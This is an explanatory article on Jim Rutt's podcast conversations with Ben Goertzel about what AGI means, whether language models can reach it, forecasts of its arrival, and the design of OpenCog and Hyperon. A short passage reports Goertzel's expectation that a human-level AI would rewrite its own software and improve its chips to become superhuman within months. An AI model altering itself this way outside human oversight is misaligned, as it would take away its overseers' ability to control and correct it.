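# Jim Rutt's conversations with Ben Goertzel on AGI, OpenCog and SingularityNET

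## Rutt, Goertzel and what they mean by general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle tasks and situations well outside what its makers programmed or trained it for, at least as broadly as people can. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, popularised the term and has spent about thirty years trying to build such a system. Jim Rutt, a former technology executive, had Goertzel as a guest on his podcast, The Jim Rutt Show, eight times between July 2019 and January 2026. They mostly discuss what AGI is and whether large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind today's chatbots, can become it. They also discuss Goertzel's own approach to AGI and who should control the result. The show publishes rough transcripts that neither man has revised, so some technical names are garbled.

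### The two men

Goertzel was born in Brazil to American parents. In the mid-1990s he started from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's idea of a mind made of many cooperating programs. As he recounts in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3* (2019), he first tried to build one at Webmind, a New York company that ran out of money when the dotcom boom collapsed in 2001. Much of the code from his second system, the Novamente Cognition Engine, went into OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, in which several AI methods work on one shared store of knowledge. He also leads SingularityNET, a blockchain-based network on which AI programs offer services and pay each other for them. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020) also lists him as chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which makes the Sophia robot, and former director of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit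 known for its warnings about superintelligent AI. Goertzel popularized the term "AGI", and Rutt usually credits him with coining it, though the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997.

Rutt's background is in business. Clearer Thinking's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023), a podcast episode with Rutt as the guest, lists him as a former chief executive of the internet company Network Solutions and former chief technology officer of Thomson-Reuters. He has also chaired the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, and Analog Design Automation, which made software for designing computer chips.

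He also does AI work himself, though he says much of it is unfinished. Since about 2000 he has been interested in neural networks with many internal loops. He would tune them by evolution, varying the network and keeping the variants that do best, because evolution works on any architecture. He started a benchmark for this around 2021 and dropped it. He has also looked for general principles in computer war games. In 2023 he was building a tool that uses an LLM to write film scripts. On Clearer Thinking he typed in two sentences about a love affair that ends in murder. The program had the LLM expand them into a synopsis, then fed the synopsis back to get a list of scenes. By November, he said, people in the industry rated its drafts about as good as a journeyman screenwriter's first draft.

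Rutt is also closer to Goertzel's projects than an interviewer usually is. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Ben Goertzel on Generative AI vs. AGI* (November 2023), he said that he had followed OpenCog from the sidelines since about 2013, and Goertzel recalled that Rutt had worked with the old version. Rutt had pressed the developers, who resisted, to spread the system over many machines. He also mentioned that he still held some of SingularityNET's tokens. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Ben Goertzel and Trent McConaghy on a Crypto Merger for AGI/ASI* (October 2024), he disclosed that he had long held tokens of both SingularityNET and McConaghy's data-market project, Ocean Protocol. He said he had acquired them at or near their first sale and bought none in the past year, and he acknowledged a "vested interest". McConaghy had also co-founded the chip-design company that Rutt chaired. Rutt does object to things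 Goertzel says, often from experience, but these are conversations between friends with some financial interests in common, which matters more for the episode about tokens than for the ones about intelligence.

### The episodes

| Episode | Date | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| EP 3 | 15 July 2019 | AGI, OpenCog, language, robotics, SingularityNET |
| Extra | 1 April 2020 | Economic and cultural effects of COVID-19 |
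| Currents 025 | 29 January 2021 | Decentralising social media |
| Currents 072 | 18 October 2022 | Limits of deep neural networks; three other routes to AGI |
| EP 211 | 28 November 2023 | Strengths and weaknesses of LLMs |
| EP 217 | 23 January 2024 | Hyperon, the rebuilt OpenCog |
| EP 260 | 1 October 2024 | Merger of crypto tokens, with Trent McConaghy |
| EP 330 | 22 January 2026 | Goertzel's worldview |

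Two of these Jim Rutt Show conversations have little to do with AGI. *On Post COVID-19 Impacts with Ben Goertzel* is a short extra in which the two bet on the future of business travel. *Ben Goertzel on Decentralizing Social Media* (2021) came after Facebook banned Rutt. The latest conversation, *Worldviews*, covers consciousness, parapsychology and reincarnation before turning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every area.

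At the end of the November 2023 recording, Rutt said he thought it was Goertzel's sixth appearance, but it is the fifth on this list. A miscount seems more likely than a missing episode, because Rutt had called the October 2022 conversation the fourth, which matches this list, and he named none between the two when he listed Goertzel's earlier episodes in 2024. The Jim Rutt Show's episode list has no conversation with Goertzel after the January 2026 episode, up to episode 346 of 2 June 2026.

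### Leaping to unfamiliar tasks

Goertzel first answered the question of what AGI is, in 2019, with a history of the field. The AI researchers of the 1950s wanted machines with roughly the kind of intelligence people have. Over the following decades, their successors found that they could write programs that did only one impressive thing. A program could play chess like a grandmaster, by methods no grandmaster uses, but couldn't play checkers until somebody reprogrammed it. This is narrow AI, which does particular tasks well but can't transfer its skill to different ones. Goertzel regards its possibility as a major discovery, because nobody in the 1950s could be sure that a machine could have such skill without broader intelligence. He introduced the term "AGI" around 2004 to distinguish general intelligence from narrow AI.

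In The Jim Rutt Show's *Ben Goertzel on Viable Paths to True AGI* (October 2022), Goertzel described the missing ability as a leap into a domain only loosely connected with anything one has done before. He and Rutt, for example, had both learned to use the internet by improvising until it worked, without help from their genes or university courses. He contrasted this with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold. He said that it did badly on "floppy" proteins, whose shape depends sensitively on the chemicals around them, and that somebody had to give it new data or change the algorithm because more computing time would not help. It would also fail on long molecules from an alien chemistry, he said, whereas a human expert on folding would enjoy the challenge and at least try.

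Rutt used himself as an example. He reckoned that he had played between 2,500 and 5,000 sessions of computer war games, across 200 or 300 titles, and that he could now pick up a new one, about spaceships or bugs, and play it quite well quite quickly. A program like DeepMind's AlphaGo, he said, might need 300 million games. The comparison is telling, but it conflates breadth of skill with the ability to learn from little data. Goertzel said in the same conversation that he would be happy for a machine to reach generality by a route unlike the human one. On his definition, then, needing huge amounts of data does not disqualify a system, and is at most a sign that the system is memorising particulars.

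Rutt and Goertzel also disagree about how intelligence generalises. Goertzel thinks it does so through abstraction, which he treats as a concise summary of experience that also covers new cases. Rutt said in November 2023 that he had come to see human general intelligence, which he called rather low-end, as largely a matter of building heuristics, or rules of thumb. Goertzel answered that the two are aspects of the same thing, because a rule that works many times already summarises many cases, and an abstraction is only useful if it generates rules. Rutt disagreed, saying that the abstraction need not be visible anywhere and can remain implicit in the heuristic. They dropped the point as too mathematical. If Rutt is right, a system could be general without containing anything an observer would recognise as a concept, and the absence of tidy abstractions inside a neural network would be weaker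 evidence against its generality.

Goertzel concedes that the definition is imprecise but is not much troubled by this, since biologists manage without an agreed definition of life. But whether a task lies outside a system's training depends on what the training included and how far from it a task must be to count. For a model trained on much of the internet, reasonable people will draw that line in different places.

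### The Legg-Hutter measure

There is a mathematical version. Shane Legg, who worked for Goertzel early in his career and later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed to score an agent by how much reward it can gather across every environment that a computer could simulate. Goertzel explained the idea to The Jim Rutt Show in words in November 2023. In symbols it is:

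Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a process that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, and E is the set of all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1 so that no single environment dominates the score. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ on a chosen reference computer. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) therefore gives simple environments more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment,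 so it serves as a definition rather than a practical test.

Goertzel has two reservations. One is what he calls wiggle room in the weights. Program length depends on the programming language, and the formula does not specify a language. Switching languages changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two, but every bit doubles or halves a weight. If one language describes chess in 20 fewer bits than another, chess counts about a million times as much under the first, and good chess players score higher.

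People also do very badly on the Legg-Hutter measure. Goertzel's stock illustration is a maze in many dimensions (275 in 2019, 977 in 2022), in which any human would be lost. Giving more weight to environments that shorter programs can generate hardly helps people, because a program that generates mazes is barely longer for 275 dimensions than for 3. Humans evolved to survive and reproduce on the surface of one planet, so they are specialists when measured across all computable environments. "Human-level" is therefore not a natural mark on the Legg-Hutter scale. A machine might score higher than every person and still be hopeless at things people find easy, which is why Goertzel treats general intelligence in the abstract and human-like general intelligence as separate topics.

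### Open-ended intelligence

A deeper complaint is that the formula rests on the assumption that intelligence means maximising a reward. Goertzel finds this an odd description of people, who may adopt a goal and abandon it the next day, or have no goal at all. He pointed Rutt to the theory of open-ended intelligence developed by David Weinbaum, known as Weaver. On this view, intelligence belongs to complex, self-organising systems that maintain themselves and their boundaries and also transform themselves into something beyond what they were. Pursuing a goal often helps them do either, but it is not their purpose.

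Goertzel uses the idea to explain where human abstraction came from. Early animals that could guess at unfamiliar kinds of attack outlived those that could only recognise familiar ones, and the same was true of finding food in a famine. In his account, people learned to abstract because they were agents with bodies to look after. The theory is suggestive, but it provides no way to score systems or rank them against each other. It can explain why a reward measure might leave something out, but researchers can't use it to determine whether a given machine has what is missing.

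### Practical tests

Goertzel thinks psychology does not settle the matter either. IQ tests identify capable people, but a machine could score well on one without being good at the things smart people are good at. He thinks Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences (musical, physical, logical and so on) comes closer, though it too is "a bit hand wavy". So he and Rutt resort to considering tasks and guessing which are "AGI-hard", meaning that narrow AI could not do them.

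Rutt likes a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in a random American kitchen. In October 2022 he knew of no machine that could even begin to do this, and Goertzel remarked that a Roomba could not cope with his living room. Goertzel suspected that narrow AI would eventually manage driving, though the variety of odd left turns had made it harder than Elon Musk and others expected.

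In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Goertzel predicted in 2022 that chatbots would fool an average person for ten minutes within a few years, but he thought that fooling him or Rutt for two hours probably required real general intelligence. He was right about the short version. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute chats took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, prompted to play a persona, for the human 73% of the time. By November 2023 Goertzel had dismissed the test as a measure altogether because he thought people were easy to fool. He thinks Turing's purpose was to argue that a machine that does everything we call intelligent should count as intelligent. Rutt thought the test had been a good stretch goal while passing it was far out of reach.

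Goertzel proposes the MIT student test, in which a robot enrols at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, takes classes as students are supposed to, and earns good grades. Rutt, an MIT graduate, objected that many MIT classes are "just kind of crunching on narrow domains", and suggested St. John's College and its great books instead. Goertzel defended the test somewhat, saying that professors try to set questions that are not already online in the same form, and he also offered a music-school version. He then largely gave the test up, saying that an LLM might pass both schools and still fall short, because a degree does not require frontier science or a new style of music.

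Goertzel replaced it with a thought experiment. If the world were filled with eight billion minimal graduates built on the LLM methods of 2023, he argued, they would recycle what they knew and produce no Einstein or Thelonious Monk. People have long redefined AI as whatever computers cannot do yet, and he worried aloud that he might be doing the same with AGI and LLMs. His defence was that the shortfall followed from how LLMs work and was not just a list of things they had so far failed to do. Rutt objected that most practising scientists do not make such creative leaps either, because funding goes to ideas that their colleagues already think are probably right. Goertzel agreed. But then the standard no longer describes individual humans, since most would fail it, and nobody can run the test on a population of machines.

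Generality is also different from usefulness. The Jim Rutt Show's *Ben Goertzel on a New Framework for AGI* (2024) covered the problems with defining AGI in economic terms, and a remark Goertzel made in 2022 illustrates one of them. He said that a company with a settled business model may want an employee only to repeat well-understood operations predictably. A machine could do a great deal of such paid work without ever leaping to anything new.

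## Whether language models can become AGI, and when AGI will come

Goertzel argues that an LLM, trained to predict the next piece of text and then tuned for particular uses, will not become AGI on its own. He made this argument on The Jim Rutt Show in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and again at length in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), a paper he and Rutt discussed that November. But he thinks LLMs could be a valuable part of an AGI, which puts him between people who expect to reach AGI by making LLMs larger and people who consider LLMs a dead end.

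### The argument

1. LLMs mostly store surface patterns, in vast numbers, from the text they train on.
2. Coping with situations unlike past experience requires concise abstractions.
3. People form abstractions because they have bodies to look after and things to get done. Predicting text does not push a network in the same direction.
4. So an LLM alone will not reach human level, at least with any realistic amount of computing power.

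A surface pattern is a regularity in the words, as opposed to a model of the things the words describe. Goertzel's example, which he thought came from the psychologist Gary Marcus, is a network that was asked how to get a big table through a small door. Its answer was to use a table saw. A table saw is a bench with a blade sticking up through it for cutting wood, not a saw for cutting up tables. Goertzel stressed that the network's training data included carpentry manuals that explain this, so it did not lack the information.

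Marcus describes such networks as very large lookup tables. Goertzel thinks this is close but not quite fair, because the networks also record how patterns overlap and which ones matter in which context. He also concedes that LLMs sometimes do abstract. His example in the paper is OthelloGPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it. But he says that learning this representation took a great deal of repetitive data, and that such abstraction is not what these networks do best. The premise is therefore about how much LLMs abstract, which makes it more plausible but harder to test than a claim that they never do.

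Goertzel bases the need for abstraction on learning theory, the mathematics of when a rule fitted to past cases will hold for new ones. One textbook result concerns a rule that takes L bits to write down, in a code chosen beforehand, and that fits m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on the examples by at most:

√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

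With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the formula allows a gap of about 2 percentage points for a rule of 1,000 bits and about 59 points for a rule of a million bits, so shorter rules have better guarantees. But the result assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples, and AGI by Goertzel's definition has to handle cases that don't. Concise abstractions may well help with those cases too, as they seem to help people, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

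The premise about bodies and action seems even weaker. It may explain how people came to think abstractly, but it doesn't rule out other routes to abstraction, and Goertzel has said he would welcome one.

In the paper, Goertzel cites work by the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans, who gave a Google language model an external memory to read from and write to. Schuurmans showed that the combination could imitate a universal computer, which can run any program, without any change to what the network had learned. Goertzel therefore objects that advanced reasoning is very unnatural for such a system, not that the system could never carry out the necessary computations.

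### What LLMs could not do in 2023

Goertzel traced two practical failings to this design. One was in long chains of reasoning, where errors compound. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a 50-step argument will be right throughout only about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 60%. Goertzel argued that companies could remove enough nonsense to please their users and still be far from what original science requires.

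Goertzel told The Jim Rutt Show in November 2023 that he had tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on some new mathematics. He and his colleague Greg Meredith had invented a kind of derivative for data structures, the formats in which programs organise information. GPT-4 worked out whether the usual rules of calculus held for it. When he asked for a second derivative, it gave a poor definition, and then a better one after he explained what was wrong. He compared this to work one might give a master's student. The model could develop an idea that people had supplied, but it could not detect when it had misunderstood.

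The other failing was banality. Goertzel asked ChatGPT for a poem honouring failure in the style of the Beat poets and got tidy rhymes about smoky haze and neon dreams. He told it to drop the rhymes and then the stanzas, but it kept the stanzas. Asking for something less clichéd made no difference to the quality. He compared the results with Allen Ginsberg's "Ode to Failure" and blamed the training method, because the most probable next words are rarely the most interesting. His judgment rests on his own taste and a few poems, though Rutt's experience was similar.

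### What sits at the hub

By late 2023 few serious systems were LLMs alone, and Goertzel thought the useful question was which part of a hybrid system served as the hub that coordinated the others. As he understood OpenAI's approach, the hub was a group of LLMs that called on other programs, such as DALL-E for images and Wolfram Alpha for calculation. In Hyperon, his own project, the hub is a network of stored knowledge, and LLMs play a supporting role. He expected an LLM with additions to fall short of AGI, but thought a different kind of system might reach it faster with an LLM added than without one.

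His reason is that the hub has to hold every kind of knowledge the parts produce. An LLM represents things in a language-like way, a logic program in a logical way, and a robot controller in yet another way. Connecting them does not by itself create a representation with all their strengths. Goertzel thinks the hub must be able to form new kinds of representation from experience to achieve that, as the human cortex does. He had no working comparison to offer, and told Rutt that Hyperon needed software that could run at scale before anyone could confirm or refute his theory.

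Goertzel also suggested possible routes to AGI other than his own. One was to restore recurrence, meaning loops that feed a network's activity back into itself. The designers of the transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, had removed most of these loops so that it could train on huge datasets. Another, from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Edward Hu, would pair an LLM with a second learner that searches for short descriptions of the patterns the LLM has found. Either system would still be largely a neural network.

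It is not always obvious which component is the hub. In Rutt's scriptwriting program, ordinary code coordinates the work, while the LLM supplies nearly all the content. Rutt had learned to ask first whether the LLM could solve its own problem, and often it could. Goertzel's paper excludes a hybrid from the LLM category if the LLM neither contributes most of the intelligence nor does most of the coordinating. This criterion matters when judging his predictions.

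### Rutt's side

Rutt accepts much of the argument. In October 2022 he said that these systems felt as if they were missing a level. He, by contrast, had drawn general lessons from at most 5,000 war-game sessions. In 2023 he said his scriptwriting team had settled on the word "banality" to describe the models' output, a word Goertzel's paper also uses. He thought one should expect banality from something like an average of everything people write, but added that clever prompts could move the output far from that average.

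Rutt was less willing to accept Goertzel's examples of failure. When Goertzel said that LLMs couldn't write a good letter, Rutt answered that he had first used GPT-3.5 to write a letter resigning from a board of advisers. It took a minute and two rounds of prompting, and he thought the letter was better than what he would have written. Rutt also cited his program's journeyman-level film scripts, and Goertzel readily accepted that example. Goertzel said his own team's models could play a decent blues guitar solo, but not at Jimi Hendrix's level. Rutt agreed that his program was nowhere near James Cameron's level, and that scientific papers were beyond LLMs at the time.

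Most people couldn't do what Hendrix did either, so the exchange weakens the argument as a claim about human-level intelligence. Rutt's view that people rely more on heuristics than on abstractions is a stronger objection, because it would make an LLM's catalogue of patterns seem closer to how people think.

They had a similar disagreement about hallucinations, the false answers that LLMs make up. Each had devised the same check: ask the same question many times in different words and compare the answers, because invented answers tend to vary more than true ones.

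Goertzel predicted that developers could remove most hallucinations from language models without a major design advance, by detecting a pattern in the network's internal activity that accompanies them. He thought this would improve products but not help achieve AGI, because people avoid hallucinating by understanding their own minds well enough to tell memory from imagination. Rutt objected that honest eyewitnesses make things up very often, as a judge or prosecutor could confirm.

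### The predictions against the results

In July 2019 Goertzel told The Jim Rutt Show that progress with neural networks in their current form would stall in three or four years. He expected them to get better at handling video and sound, then run into problems that needed abstraction. He thought tweaking the networks probably would not solve those problems, and that combining them with logic would become a big field.

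He was wrong about the networks, since the period he named ended with ChatGPT and GPT-4, both built on the transformer, which Google researchers had introduced in 2017. In his paper, Goertzel conceded that part of a related claim he made in 2015 was no longer true. He had written that nobody had yet shown how to get abstract reasoning or complex language processing from systems of this kind. His expectation about hybrids has held up better, since developers now routinely connect LLMs to calculators, code interpreters and proof checkers.

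Goertzel made more specific predictions in 2023. He told Rutt that LLMs could not do original multi-step science or make art that wasn't banal, and that the next few incremental releases, or "dot versions", would not either. He allowed that GPT-6 might manage an average master's thesis in science. He went further in the paper, where he wrote that it seemed intuitively clear to him that no variation on transformers would reach human level in complex reasoning, which he equated with PhD-level research.

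In May 2026, OpenAI used AI to disprove an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a result the podcaster Liron Shapira discussed on his livestream. This is PhD-level research, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that these systems can only recycle what they have seen.

This can be read as a plain failure of the prediction, or as a sign that today's agents, which companies train to reason at length and use tools, are no longer the LLMs that Goertzel described. The second reading has some merit. A proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, makes errors less likely to compound because the system can discard a bad step and try again. Goertzel's own paper includes an early sign of how much tools can add. GPT-4 failed a logic puzzle about prime numbers in June 2023, but by September it could solve the puzzle with a tool for running code.

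But Goertzel's definitions mostly rule out this defence. He explicitly counted hybrids in which an LLM directs other tools as LLMs, and he knew that companies already used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to tune them. He excluded only future systems with radically new designs or learning methods, and systems in which the LLM played a lesser part. Unless the system behind the Erdős result is one of these, his prediction about reasoning failed, at least for mathematics, and either LLM-centred systems can form the abstractions he thought they lacked or frontier mathematics needs fewer of them than he supposed.

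The prediction's failure in mathematics may not extend to other fields. Mathematics has unusually reliable checkers, while experimental sciences have to wait for the results of experiments. Art, including poetry, has no agreed test, so a result in mathematics is little evidence about his prediction on art. His narrower prediction, about the next few incremental releases after November 2023, could also be right even though the broader one was wrong.

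### What Goertzel says is missing now

Goertzel had debated Shapira a few days before that livestream, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (May 2026), an episode of Shapira's show about the dangers of AI. He now said LLMs could do mathematics and work out new physics theories, in their own erratic way. He still thought they were derivative, poor at several kinds of memory, and bad at grounding their reasoning in reality. He said developers had partly made up for the poor grounding by running an LLM in a loop with a code interpreter or a program that verifies proofs.

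Goertzel stressed continual learning most. A company trains a model, freezes its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and offers that version until the next one is ready, whereas a brain keeps learning while it thinks. Networks that keep training on new material tend to lose what they learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting), and he doubts that more computing power alone will solve this. He thinks the external memories that companies attach to their models are a sensible way to improve a product but not a route to AGI.

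This is a change of emphasis from his 2023 paper, which put updating a network's weights as new data comes in first on a list of modest improvements he expected LLM companies to work on over the next few years. By 2026 he was presenting its absence as a fundamental obstacle. The problem may have proved harder than he had thought, which would support his case. But his list of what LLMs lack has also changed as they have improved, a habit he warned himself against in 2023.

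His view on creativity has changed less. He told Shapira that nobody is trying to solve it because companies can automate much of the economy without it. Even if he is right about their incentives, creativity could still emerge as a by-product of other work, as may have happened with the Erdős result.

### When AGI will come

Goertzel has doubts about LLMs, but he is not cautious about predicting when AGI will come. He thinks the missing ideas already exist in older AI research and mostly need to be combined properly.

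| When he spoke | Forecast | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Five to 30 years | 2024 to 2049 |
| November 2023 | 60-40 in favour within five years | Probably by late 2028 |
| May 2026 | About 2029, possibly 2027 or 2032 | 2027 to 2032 |

The 2023 odds were up from 50-50, the figure Rutt remembered from their previous conversation. Goertzel's central estimate hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, and if anything moved a few months later, despite very rapid progress. This is not necessarily inconsistent, since someone who doubts that LLMs lead to AGI should not bring the date forward much because LLMs improve.

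The year 2029 comes from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 extended the trend in computing power to estimate when ordinary machines would match the capacity of a human brain. Goertzel says he agreed with that date at the time. However, the method projects only hardware and assumes that the software will catch up, which is the point in dispute. Goertzel's earlier record is also mixed. Around 2007 he gave talks saying that human-level AGI was possible in ten years "if we really, really try". When Shapira raised this, he answered that the species had not really tried until ChatGPT. That may be true, but a forecast with such a condition is very hard to prove wrong.

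Goertzel disagrees with Kurzweil about how quickly AI would advance after AGI. Kurzweil put the singularity, when a single machine would surpass the whole human species, in 2045. Goertzel expects AI well beyond human level within six to 12 months of AGI. He reasons that a human-level system could rewrite its own software to run ten or a hundred times more efficiently on the same machines, and then improve the chips. He suspects it would take that long only if the system were wary of altering its own mind.

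## How OpenCog and Hyperon are meant to work

Goertzel's design centers on a network of stored knowledge that several AI methods read and rewrite at the same time. His first system, Webmind, was a loose population of programs spread across the internet, and he hoped intelligence would emerge from their interaction. OpenCog grew out of Webmind's successor, Novamente. Goertzel told The Jim Rutt Show in July 2019 that OpenCog was a more controlled attempt, with a carefully chosen set of methods designed to work closely together. Since about 2021, his team has been rebuilding OpenCog from the ground up as Hyperon.

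Goertzel takes the human mind as a guide but does not try to copy the brain. On The Jim Rutt Show in October 2022, he compared this approach to the invention of aircraft. Engineers borrowed wings from birds, but when flapping proved too difficult, they fixed the wings in place and found another means of propulsion. Goertzel starts with the things a mind does, such as perceiving, planning, remembering facts and remembering how to do things, then looks for a good algorithm for each and a way to connect them.

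### The shared store and the methods that use it

OpenCog's store of knowledge is the AtomSpace, a network of nodes and links. Each has a type. A node might stand for the concept "crime novel", and a link might state that one concept falls under another. Nodes and links can also carry numbers. Truth values indicate how likely a claim is to be true, and attention values indicate how much it matters at the moment. OpenCog keeps the network in a computer's working memory, where four main methods act on it:

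- Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draws uncertain conclusions from uncertain claims.
- MOSES evolves small programs by generating candidates, keeping those that do best and producing new ones from them. The results go into the AtomSpace as pieces of network.
- Economic Attention Networks (ECAN) spreads attention values through the network, so that the other methods can concentrate on what matters.
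- Deep neural networks recognise patterns in images, sound and other data, and OpenCog adds nodes to represent what they find.

ECAN is necessary because a reasoning program could combine almost anything with anything else. A million claims form about 500 billion pairs, most of which produce nothing interesting.

*Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2014) presented this kind of design as a practical roadmap to human-level AGI. By 2022 Goertzel's teams were using OpenCog to analyse genetic data from flies and humans, and to help run Sophia and other humanoid robots. Neither use requires the broad intelligence that the roadmap was meant to achieve.

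### A deduction in PLN

Suppose a bookseller knows that 80% of one author's books are crime novels and that 90% of the shop's crime novels are paperbacks. Crime novels make up 30% of the shop's stock, and paperbacks make up 50%. What share of the author's books are paperbacks?

Let A be the author's books, B crime novels and C paperbacks. PLN's deduction rule, in the version that assumes independence, is:

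P(C|A) = P(B|A) · P(C|B) + (1 − P(B|A)) · (P(C) − P(B) · P(C|B)) / (1 − P(B))

P(C|A) is the probability that something is a C, given that it is an A. The first term covers the author's crime novels and is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second term covers the other 20% of the author's books. Paperback crime novels make up 27% of the shop's stock (0.3 × 0.9), and other paperbacks make up 23%. Since 70% of the stock isn't crime, about 33% of the non-crime books are paperbacks (0.23 / 0.7). The second term is therefore 0.2 × 0.33, or about 0.07. Adding the two terms gives a probability of about 0.79 that one of the author's books is a paperback.

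The assumption is that once you know whether a book is a crime novel, knowing who wrote it tells you nothing more about its binding. That may be badly wrong. If this author's publisher only makes hardbacks, the true answer is zero, but the rule still gives 0.79. For an author with less than 3% of the shop's stock, any answer from 0 to 100% is consistent with the four figures. The rule therefore gives a sensible default rather than a proof, and a long chain of such deductions can end up far from the truth. PLN partly allows for this by also recording how much evidence supports an estimate. But a system that relies on PLN also needs a way to notice exceptions, which is one reason to have other methods working on the same knowledge store.

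### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel coined the term "cognitive synergy" for different AI methods helping each other when one gets stuck. If PLN runs out of useful inferences, MOSES might supply a new idea, or a perception network might supply a comparison with something seen or heard. If a neural network can't identify an object in a video, PLN might infer by analogy what it probably is.

OpenCog's methods work on the same network in real time and largely exchange probabilities. Goertzel thinks that for one method to help another that is stuck, it needs access to the other's unfinished work, including its goal and where it stopped. Most software engineers would instead build such a system from modules that accept a request and return an answer without exposing how they work, which he thinks hides too much. He acknowledges that OpenCog resembles the "blackboard" systems of the 1980s, in which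 several programs also shared a workspace, but says those did not have the same focus on graphs and probabilities.

In 2019, Rutt added that in people and animals, clues also seem to flow from higher levels of the mind back down to perception, because a scene makes more sense with some objects in it than with others. Goertzel said he had always meant perception and the higher levels to help each other. He thought that the vision networks of the time probably modelled what the brain does in the first half-second or so, and that people who need longer are often using background knowledge. His team had run simple experiments connecting a neural network to OpenCog's reasoning. For these, they mostly adjusted the pattern matcher, the tool that searches the AtomSpace.

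The disadvantage of cognitive synergy is complexity. Clean interfaces let a programmer replace one module without touching the rest, but cognitive synergy requires each method to interpret the others' intermediate states. The number of pairs grows quickly, from six for four methods to 28 for eight. Goertzel told Rutt in 2022 that variety and complexity had been the main challenge of his approach. He and his colleagues were trying to address this mathematically by expressing logical reasoning, perception and the learning of procedures as special cases of one abstract algorithm, which they could then build into a programming language.

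### What Hyperon adds

In a post to the *AGI Discussion Forum* (2021), Goertzel named two key parts of the early Hyperon design: an AtomSpace distributed over many machines and a new version of Atomese, OpenCog's language, which became MeTTa (short for Meta Type Talk). He later told Rutt that the old system was hard to use and to scale. The team could have worked around the difficulty of using it, but the two problems together justified starting again. They returned to the subject on The Jim Rutt Show in January 2024 and also discussed technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts in old code that make later changes harder.

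Hyperon's AtomSpace is a metagraph. A link in an ordinary graph joins two nodes, but a link in a metagraph can join many nodes and can also point to another link or to a whole section of the network. This makes it easy to store claims about claims. For example, "Goertzel coined the term AGI" can be a link between a person and a term, and Rutt's belief in that claim can be a link from Rutt to the first link. The system can then record that Rutt believes the claim without treating the claim as true.

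MeTTa programs are pieces of the metagraph, and they work by finding and rewriting other pieces, which may also be programs. One program could therefore search for another that keeps repeating the same calculation and replace it with a shortcut. MOSES already stored programs in the old AtomSpace, but MeTTa makes this the normal way to write software for the system. MeTTa does not obviously solve the usability problem. Goertzel called it probably the most abstract programming language ever created, and joked that a university could use it to get rid of 99% of its first-year programming students. His team was building easier languages on top of it.

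Goertzel told The Jim Rutt Show in November 2023 that Hyperon is better suited than an LLM to examining itself. He argued that an LLM predicts sequences but is itself a program, so it is poorly suited to finding patterns in its own workings, whereas Hyperon looks for patterns in metagraphs and is itself a metagraph. He also expects this to shorten the path from human-level to superhuman AI, which is a safety concern as well as a selling point. But a system that can read and change its own code won't necessarily know which changes would improve it, just as human programmers often don't know which changes would improve their own software.

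LLMs and other neural networks sit at the edge of Hyperon and supply its metagraph with information. Their role has grown, for example in processing language. In 2019 Goertzel's team was trying to get OpenCog to learn grammar from raw text, and planned to convert the parsed sentences into logical statements. The results were improving every month but were still worse than those of parsers trained on sentences that people had diagrammed. By late 2023 he was using LLMs to translate English directly into logic. He had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 for the job and found that Anthropic's Claude did it better than GPT-4 after seeing a few examples. This division of labour is sensible, but it means that a Hyperon system could owe much of its apparent understanding to the LLM, so a fair test would have to separate the LLM's contribution from that of the rest of the system.

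*OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), an overview by Goertzel and colleagues, describes Hyperon as a collection of algorithms, data structures, mathematics and theories that also have meaning on their own. It adds that "branded software systems" tend to matter less technically than they appear to. Some of the parts could therefore be useful even if Hyperon as a whole does not lead to AGI.

### Is it old-fashioned AI?

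In 2022, Rutt put to Goertzel the common criticism that his approach was a new version of "good old-fashioned AI", in which experts tried to write down everything a machine needed to know. According to this criticism, driving had shown that the world has too many peculiarities for that.

Goertzel replied that he had disliked this kind of AI so much in the 1980s that he took his doctorate in mathematics instead. He said its researchers wrote knowledge in a logical notation, ignored uncertainty, and typed in facts by hand, and he keeps only the notation. OpenCog's logic handles probabilities and can tolerate contradictions, and its knowledge is supposed to come from learning. He sees no conflict between logic and learning or perception, because a logical term can stand for a single pixel.

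This is a good answer to the charge that he is repeating the old mistake. It doesn't fully answer Rutt's concern about peculiarities, because the learning still has to cope with them, and it is an open question whether it can do so at scale. People also no longer type in the facts, but they still design much of the system by hand, including the methods, the types of memory and how the parts cooperate.

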